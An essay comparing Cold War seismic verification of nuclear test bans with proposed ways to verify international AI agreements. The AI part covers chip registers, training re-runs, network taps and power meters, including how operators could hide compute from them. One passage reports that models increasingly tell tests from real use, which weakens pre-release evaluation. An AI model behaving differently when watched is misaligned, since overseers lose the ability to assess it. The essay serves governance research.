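On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Slow adoption would offer the least protection in that case. The co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

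Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system, automating their work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who could then help build better systems. Chan and colleagues think this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. As evidence that it may be starting, they cite Anthropic's own report that its systems completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

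Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of efficiency. Each doubling then arrives sooner than the last if *r* is greater than 1, while progress slows if *r* is less than 1, even though the workforce keeps growing. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several fields of software in 2024 and got results both above and below 1. Chips might also limit progress, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for their own thinking. InfoCom reports that the paper's co-authors accept that hardware, diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent an explosion.

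Chan and colleagues ask governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to require reports on how much research AI is doing. They also want governments to write emergency plans and develop ways of slowing an explosion, such as a speed limit on capabilities and the option of shutting down high-stakes experiments. These proposals are more specific than those in "Pacing the Frontier", and staff of rival companies have put their names to them. But the authors are a selected group. HotNews.ro points out in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that LeCun took no part.

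Researchers disagree about the effect of AI's growing role in research. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, experts discussed both the view that it will lead to rapid acceleration and the view that it is a mundane extension of existing software tools. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

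Company researchers may be more convinced than academics that progress will be rapid because they see unreleased models that academics do not. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress, and they hold equity that rises in value if investors expect it too. An outsider cannot easily tell these explanations apart. Officials seeking advice on AI may therefore have to choose between informed advisers and disinterested ones, whereas officials who consulted the nuclear physicist Hans Bethe did not.

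### Whether AI safety is itself an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that the people most worried about advanced AI already form an epistemic community. They trace it to groups interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its members sustained it through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

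This community mostly fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members share a value, preventing a catastrophe for humanity, and a causal belief, that capable systems with badly specified goals could escape control. Most also share a broad policy aim, that governments should be able to slow or stop dangerous development. They do not share tests of validity, because some rely on experiments with real models, others on forecasts, and others on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. Ahmed and colleagues are right that a community exists, but it lacks the shared tests that gave nuclear scientists much of their standing with governments that did not share their values.

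The views of AI safety specialists are not representative of AI researchers at large. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, without specifying a cause. That is two and a half times the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, although the questions were not identical. The people who speak out are often even more worried. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to Smartmania.

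Researchers inside AI companies may still be right about the risk, and some of them know the newest systems better than anyone outside. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger is well placed to judge, but his estimate is not the consensus among AI researchers.

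### Three collective assessments

Governments that want a broader view can turn to documents experts write together, the most thorough of which is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published that February, with a staff office run by Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. More than thirty writers drafted it and sent early versions to specialists. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a combined draft. The writers had to consider these comments but could reject them.

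The government nominees on the AI panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. This makes the report more independent than the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, but also gives it less official weight. The panel list covers 29 countries, including China, India, Britain and France, as well as the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The United States, which had a nominee on the panel for the first edition, is not listed.

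Experts from both sides of the debate worked on the report. Bengio chaired it, Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Kapoor was one of the writers. They agreed that capabilities are improving quickly but unevenly, and that criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. They also agreed that tests before release have become less reliable, because models can more often tell a test from real use. They did not try to settle where the trend leads, and considered it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. It does not recommend a policy, which helps to explain how so many people could work on one text.

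Parts of the report were soon out of date. It said in February that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and three months later METR's result was six times as long. Negotiators can get common background from an annual report, but not a current account of what AI models can do.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers a narrower subject. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April, and their hosts published the result in May. The participants sorted safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and intervening in systems after release. They also argued that rivals have a common interest in some of this work, much as competing aircraft makers gain from sharing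 information about crashes. Singapore's government backed the meeting, but no other government signed the document. It is an agreement about what to study, so people who disagree about the size of the danger could support it fairly easily.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest formal mandate. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not recommend any. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. American officials said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

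China has taken part in both intergovernmental assessments, while the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, left one and voted against the other. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, go further on policy than the assessments but bind only the individuals who signed them. American scientists contributed to all three, but their government is not obliged to accept what they wrote.

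### Teller and Bethe

Nuclear scientists also disagreed in public, most famously Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had worked together at Los Alamos during the war. In 1950 they disagreed about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Calculations showed that Teller's first design would fail, but in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, which convinced Bethe. A test in the Pacific in November 1952 confirmed that a hydrogen bomb could work. Bethe had hoped that such a bomb would prove impossible, but he accepted the physics and helped to build it.

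By the late 1950s Teller and Bethe agreed on what nuclear bombs do but not on whether to stop testing them. Teller expected the Soviet Union to cheat and thought that American safety depended on better warheads. Bethe thought that a ban would preserve an American lead and could slow the arms race. Bethe still accepted technical findings that hurt his own case. He checked a RAND Corporation theory that cavities could muffle explosions, found it sound and presented it to the Soviets in Geneva in 1959. The following year he wrote in *The Atlantic* that presenting it had embarrassed him because it implied that the Soviets would cheat on a massive scale.

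AI researchers are more deeply divided than the nuclear scientists were, because they disagree about what kind of thing they are building. They dispute whether an AI system might have aims of its own, a question that never divided Teller and Bethe over the bomb. They also cannot settle their dispute with a test in the Pacific, because the pessimists would be proved right only by the event everyone wants to prevent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at between 60 and 80 per cent, others considered it low, and a third group said that too little was known to give a figure.

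Adler's arms controllers also disagreed about causes, and they succeeded because they agreed on what to do next. AI researchers have made some progress towards that kind of agreement. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written a widely read scenario of runaway AI. The two groups agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that audits and public reporting are worthwhile, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, though they still disagreed about how likely one was. Their agreement would support the auditors and reporting duties in the September 2026 paper, but it does not cover a speed limit on AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may have powerful models.

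## How seismology made test-ban claims checkable

Teller and Bethe could read the same record of ground motion and agree on most of what it showed, whatever they thought of a test ban. For rivals to check each other's claims, each side must be able to measure something without relying on the other's word. Both must also know how that measurement relates to what the treaty limits and how large the error might be, and other scientists need access to the records so they can repeat the work. Seismologists could already measure the waves from an underground explosion in 1958, but they took about thirty years to work out the rest. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes the method as it stood near the end of the Cold War.

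### Detecting and identifying an explosion

The first step is to detect a signal. Seismometers can pick up extremely small movements, so the main obstacle is background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic. Seismologists reduce it by choosing quiet sites and combining the signals from many instruments. In July 1985 a group of instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet explosion 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1989) estimated that the same instruments could detect unmuffled explosions of 0.1 kilotons or less at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

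Seismologists then use the differences in when waves reach different stations to work out where the event took place and roughly how deep it was. This rules out most earthquakes, since more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be explosions or in places where nobody could plausibly have set one off.

For the remaining events, seismologists look at the kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock about equally in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves, or P waves, that travel through the body of the Earth. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more shear waves and stronger waves along the Earth's surface. Seismologists compare the two by calculating two seismic magnitudes, which are logarithmic measures of ground motion. Both have the form

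magnitude = log(*A*/*T*) + correction for distance

Here *A* is the size of the ground motion in nanometres and *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds. The body-wave magnitude, *m*b, uses P waves with cycles of about one second, while the surface-wave magnitude, *M*s, uses waves with cycles of about 20 seconds. An explosion usually has a much lower *M*s than an earthquake with the same *m*b. The comparison is harder for explosions below about 50 kilotons, because distant stations may not pick up their surface waves. That was one reason American seismologists wanted stations inside the Soviet Union.

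Mining blasts are harder to rule out than earthquakes because they push outwards, as nuclear tests do. Mining engineers usually fire a large blast as a series of charges about a fifth of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the seismic record. If they fire all the charges at once, the waves look much like those of a small nuclear test, and investigators may need to look for radioactive gas or visit the site.

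In the early 1990s some experts feared that there were too many mining blasts for anyone to monitor a complete ban. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) checked this against records from more than 30 regions. Countries were using about five million tons of chemical explosives a year. If all of it had shaken the ground as efficiently as a nuclear test at Semipalatinsk, stations would have recorded several blasts an hour as large as a well-muffled five-kiloton nuclear test. They recorded about a hundredth of that number, because ordinary blasting produces seismic waves very inefficiently.

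### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

To check the limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, seismologists also had to estimate an explosion's yield, or energy. They used the relation

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment published the form of this equation but not the constants the US government used, which were classified. Khalturin and colleagues give values from open research: *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. Rearranging the equation gives the yield:

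*Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*)

For an explosion of magnitude 6.0, the two sets of constants give

- Nevada: 10^((6.0 − 3.92)/0.81) ≈ 370 kilotons
- Semipalatinsk: 10^((6.0 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 117 kilotons

The same record could therefore indicate a test at more than twice the legal limit or one well within it, depending on which site's constants are used. By these formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who used the Nevada constants would mistake any Soviet test between those two magnitudes for a violation.

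The difference comes from the rock deep below the test sites. Nevada lies in a region that tectonic plates are still deforming. The rock beneath it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them well. American seismologists had worked out their formula mostly from Nevada tests, because Moscow had announced the yields of only a few of its own. To apply the formula to Soviet tests, they had to subtract a correction from the magnitude, and they disagreed about its size.

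Seismologists could check this with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock. Among explosions with the same surface-wave magnitude, P-wave magnitudes were about 0.3 to 0.4 lower for Nevada than for the Soviet sites. Studies of heat flow and wave speeds also pointed to hot rock under Nevada. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the US government to use a larger correction, and it raised the correction several times.

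The Reagan administration nevertheless repeated its accusation against the Soviets in 1987. People who suspected cheating pointed out that some Soviet tests had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown about two years after the treaty was signed. Other experts thought the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

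Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used unclassified data and a correction of 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest Kazakh explosions from 1976 to 1986. Their P-wave estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves where possible lowered the average to 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, but so could about the same number of American tests. Random error would produce this result, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, called the claims of Soviet cheating incorrect.

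American officials often said that seismic estimates of Soviet yields were accurate to a factor of two. With an estimate of 150 kilotons, the true yield would then be between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time. Most seismologists thought they could reduce the factor to about 1.5 by combining several types of wave. Calibrating the test site with explosions of known yield, as the two governments began to do in 1988, could reduce it to 1.3, which would narrow the range for the same estimate to about 115 to 195 kilotons.

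Even with the wider range, a country could not safely test at 300 kilotons. It could not predict whether random error would make a particular test look larger or smaller than it was, and each further violation would make exposure more likely. A systematic error is more dangerous, because a country that discovers one before its rival can exploit it. In this case, the systematic error made the Soviet Union look guilty and gave it no extra room to cheat.

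### Decoupling and other ways to hide a test

Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, and three colleagues developed the theory that a large cavity could muffle an underground explosion, which Bethe presented in Geneva in 1959. Seismologists call this way of hiding a test decoupling. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock flexes without breaking, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves.

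Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, used the Geneva talks' figure of 70 cubic metres of cavity per ton of yield. At that ratio, a one-kiloton test would need 70,000 cubic metres, or a sphere about 51 metres across, and a ten-kiloton test would need a sphere about 110 metres across.

Latter's theory predicted that a cavity in salt would make the signal about 300 times weaker than that of an ordinary explosion in Nevada's soft volcanic rock. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) concluded that a cavity no bigger than some that already existed could hide a 20-kiloton device from the Geneva control system, which the experts had designed to identify explosions of five kilotons.

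American scientists first tested the idea with chemical explosives, in the Cowboy experiments. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* analyses eight of the shots, fired in two spherical cavities. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. This factor is not directly comparable with the predicted 300, because it compares two explosions in salt, but the test showed that decoupling worked and gave negotiators a measured figure. A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.8, so the magnitude of a five-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would fall from about 5.0 to 3.1.

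The Office of Technology Assessment did not consider decoupling, or muffling a test by firing it in a large cavity, a credible way to hide tests above ten kilotons. Nobody could secretly build a large and strong enough cavity, and seismic stations would probably detect even a muffled explosion of that size. A country might be able to decouple a test of between one or two kilotons and ten in salt, and a smaller test in either salt or granite. Decoupling weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of 70 but high-frequency waves probably by only seven to ten, so it would be less effective against stations close enough to record the high frequencies. A country could also fire a muffled test during a large mining blast, and this combination worried the experts more than either method alone.

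High frequencies also help seismologists detect a test deliberately hidden in an earthquake's signal. In one case, waves from a large earthquake reached Norway about a minute before waves from a half-kiloton Soviet explosion. The explosion was invisible in the usual low-frequency record, but seismologists could see it clearly when they filtered the same record for higher frequencies.

### How government money built an open science

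Much of this knowledge came from Project Vela Uniform, a research programme on underground tests that the US Defense Department began after the first Geneva talks. It paid for instruments, experimental explosions, university research and the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which by the late 1960s had about 120 stations in some 60 countries. The stations used the same types of instrument, so scientists could compare records from different countries without having to allow for differences in equipment. Scientists anywhere could order copies.

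The network was just as useful for studying earthquakes. Its records helped confirm the theory of plate tectonics, partly through the work of Sykes, who later estimated the Soviet yields. A military programme had therefore trained and equipped many scientists whose careers did not depend on designing weapons, and some of them could challenge the government's accusations against Moscow. Scientists outside the United States could check the evidence too. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), from Norway and Britain, analysed all 96 explosions that public earthquake bulletins had reported at one part of the Semipalatinsk site between 1965 and 1988.

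In 1960, the Soviet delegation in Geneva reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced the same seismic signal as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada would have. Latter did not believe the report because the Soviets had supplied no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues write that the difference between the test sites now makes the report understandable. If the Soviets had released their data, American scientists might have had an early clue to the error that later made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

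The field was never completely open, as the classified constants show, and working in it can still be dangerous. Valerio and McCarthy (2026) report in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* that Senator Edward Markey and supporters of the American seismologist Youlin Chen say China has held Chen on spying charges since November 2024.

### How much undetected cheating a state will accept

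Better seismology reduced the size of test that a country could hope to hide, but could not reduce it to zero. Verification, the use of technical means to check that a party keeps a commitment, therefore always leaves a political decision about how much risk to accept. In 1988 most experts thought a good network inside the Soviet Union, together with strict rules on testing, could monitor a limit of about five kilotons. Individual estimates ranged from one to ten kilotons, partly because experts disagreed about how confident a government needed to be.

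*Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that even a large network inside a country could not be guaranteed to identify every test. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* therefore called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms". The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a total ban could still be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the harm from any small tests that went unnoticed. Seismometers cannot resolve this disagreement, because they cannot measure how much a country would gain from secret tests of a kiloton or less. The office suggested that governments wanting tighter limits could start with a limit of ten kilotons, build a network designed to monitor much smaller tests, and lower the limit as they gained experience.

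The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) now runs an international monitoring system, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for waves and test for radioactive material. According to CTBTO (2026), the system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Smaller events can still cause disputes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which an American official said was almost certainly an explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he also said China had used decoupling.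 China denied conducting a test.

The Semipalatinsk constants come from another site and much larger explosions, so they give only a rough estimate of the yield for such a magnitude. They imply about five tons for an explosion in solid rock, but about 1.5 kilotons if a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 70. Ben Dando of NORSAR, the Norwegian monitoring centre, told NPR that the wave ratios were consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not confidently determine their cause from those data alone.

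The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled explosion, the kind of test Washington accuses China of hiding.

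## What AI verification research can and cannot check

A seismic station in Norway could record a Soviet nuclear explosion without Moscow's permission, but training an AI model sends no such signal abroad. A satellite can show that a large data centre exists and gives off heat, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Researchers who work on AI verification therefore mostly design methods that a government would have to allow inside its own data centres. They try to make these methods hard to cheat while protecting everyone's secrets.

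AI verification research is only a few years old. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces its start to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks. Amodo builds measuring equipment for AI verification, so it has an interest in the field's success.

### What a treaty might limit

A treaty could limit how much computing power developers use, what their models can do, what people use the models for, or how fast AI systems take over AI research. The evidence inspectors need depends on which of these the treaty limits.

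| Limit | Possible rule | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Approval for any run above 10^26 FLOP | Who owns the chips and what ran on them | Hidden chips, and software that needs less computing |
| Dangerous capabilities | No release of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the released one | A model may behave differently in tests |
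| Uses | No AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons | Access to the systems that contain the model | Those systems are military secrets, and a copied model needs few chips |
| Pace of automated research | A ceiling on the computing that AI systems use for AI research | How a company divides its chips between research and customers | The two kinds of work look much alike from outside |

Training compute is the easiest target for verification because it requires chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, sets its limits in FLOP and would track chips to enforce them.

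In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the verification work is the same whatever the rule. A government declares what its large data centres are doing. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place, that the resulting models have the required properties, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues add that verifying a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. Inspectors could prove that every model stayed below 10^26 FLOP and still miss a dangerous one.

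### Counting and inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking compliance with rules on AI training by inspecting the chips used for it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Governments would keep a register of AI chips. The chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and their owner would keep enough information about each training run to explain those records. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and trace each record back to the run that produced it.

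A register of advanced AI chips is feasible because few companies can make them, so governments could count the chips at the factory and follow each sale. It would be much harder to find the chips already sold. Shavit estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, and the number has grown many times over since. China is also developing its own chip industry, so a complete register would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

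How many chips would a violation take? Suppose a treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer wants to finish one secretly in 100 days, or 8.64×10^6 seconds. If each chip performs an effective 4×10^14 operations a second, the developer needs

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

This assumes that each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40 per cent utilisation, and works on the run for the whole period. A developer that took a year would need about 7,900 chips. With chips four times as fast, a 100-day run would need about 7,200.

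A project of this size is hard to hide. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 29,000 of them need about 40 megawatts, enough for roughly 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines, and electricity companies know who uses that much power. But a government could spread the run over several smaller sites or put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods.

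Inspectors can already visit a data centre and compare its chips with a register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as somewhat less intrusive and less well established. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares include on-site inspectors, while only four include monitoring by the chips themselves. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

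Random sampling keeps the labour manageable. If a share *q* of an owner's chips holds evidence of a violation, the probability that *n* random inspections all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need

*n* = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 1 per cent, *n* is 299 inspections. The calculation assumes that the register is complete, that the owner cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose or swap them afterwards, and that inspectors recognise the evidence whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about 600 inspections. If the owner used only unregistered chips, no number of inspections would be enough.

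The 29,000 chips in the first example would be 1 per cent of a stock of 2.9 million. In a stock of ten million they would be about 0.3 per cent, and inspectors would have to make more than 1,000 inspections. Shavit also allowed for chips that took part in a run but saved no record of it. He assumed that each chip saves a record at random, on average once every ten days, so a chip that works on a run for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one.

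On these assumptions, Shavit estimated that a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 1.3×10^26 FLOP anywhere among ten million H100s would take about 6,000 inspections a year. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips three times as fast would take 232,000 inspections. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the larger number would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. This chance of detection applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a record saved before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation.

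### Records on the chip

Large AI models do not fit on one chip, so developers spread each model's weights over many. In Shavit's design, a chip's built-in software pauses work at random moments and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It computes a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the data but no one can turn back into it. The owner keeps the copy, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that inspectors trust. When inspectors later find the hash, they ask the owner for the data that produced it. The owner cannot pass off another model, because its hash would be different.

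An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security, though Shavit expected most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. Scientists also use the same chips for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from AI training on the chip itself, so some chips would have to be exempt from recording.

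Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this kind of recording is one to five years away. Baker and colleagues say that security features inside the chip could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what the chip did, but that they pose unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. One challenge is that American and Chinese officials could each have reason to fear that a company from the other country had built a backdoor into its chips' recording software.

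### Re-running part of a training run

A hash shows that a chip held part of a certain model, but not how the developer trained it. Shavit's scheme therefore requires developers to keep a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the model from successive stages. Inspectors cannot repeat a whole run because it would take as much computing as the original. They can instead choose a few stages at random, retrain from the saved copy on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next copy.

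Scher and Thiergart write that re-running parts of a training run can check practically all of its properties, including the model's design and the training data. The training transcript contains the developer's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart propose sending it to a data centre that both sides trust.

The main technical obstacle is rounding. Chips can add the same long list of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding errors. Two honest runs of the same computation can therefore give slightly different results, and if inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator could hide cheating within that tolerance. Researchers have largely overcome this for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of a language model's output on four types of Nvidia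 chip, provided the operator discloses a few details about the software and hardware. An inspector could then treat any difference as a failure. *DiFR* (2025) instead describes a way of checking inference despite the numerical noise, but its tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common method in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

Training is harder to verify. According to *OVIG* (2026), training runs are hard to repeat exactly when developers have optimised the software for speed, and mathematical proofs that a run happened as claimed still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

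*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a less compute-intensive method on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. The software takes a quick fingerprint of the model after each training step, links the fingerprints in a chain that nobody can alter later, and occasionally repeats a step to check it. At the largest size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The figures are encouraging, but Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust one another's papers. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot take apart or imitate deliberately obscured software, which may be reasonable for a university group but not for a government with its own codebreakers.

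### Network taps and power meters

Even if verifiers could re-run computations perfectly, they would check only the work that an operator declares. Some researchers want to find undeclared work by monitoring data centres with devices outside the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) sets out a design for a device that would hash all data passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world, and give inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, by the same formula as for chip inspections.

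A cheat could also smuggle information out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels, so the device would rewrite both. It would split the light in the optical cable so that each side could check the same signal without relying on a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a demonstration model would take a small team of engineers a few months. The device would make it difficult to send the results of secret training out by cable, but it would not detect the training directly. Guards would still have to stop someone from carrying the results out on a disk.

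Power meters are simpler, and researchers have tested them on real chips. Every operation uses some energy, so a meter that the operator cannot reach puts a ceiling on how many operations took place. The ceiling is loose because the energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers and the voltage of the chip, both of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy saved on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived the most that a perfect meter could miss:

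hidden operations = (*D* × *S* + *O*) ÷ *L*

*D* is the number of declared operations, *S* is the gap between the highest and lowest energy a declared operation might use, *O* is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and *L* is the lowest energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the machine's maximum capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a simpler format that runs faster. An arrangement designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work, the worst-case figure fell to 0.059. Even then, if 0.059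 also held for chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, readings from about 200,000 of them could not rule out a secret 10^26 FLOP run over 100 days.

A meter may be better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software was given recordings of permitted work, when the chip was running a finished model (inference) or standing idle, and flagged anything that looked different. In a day of monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

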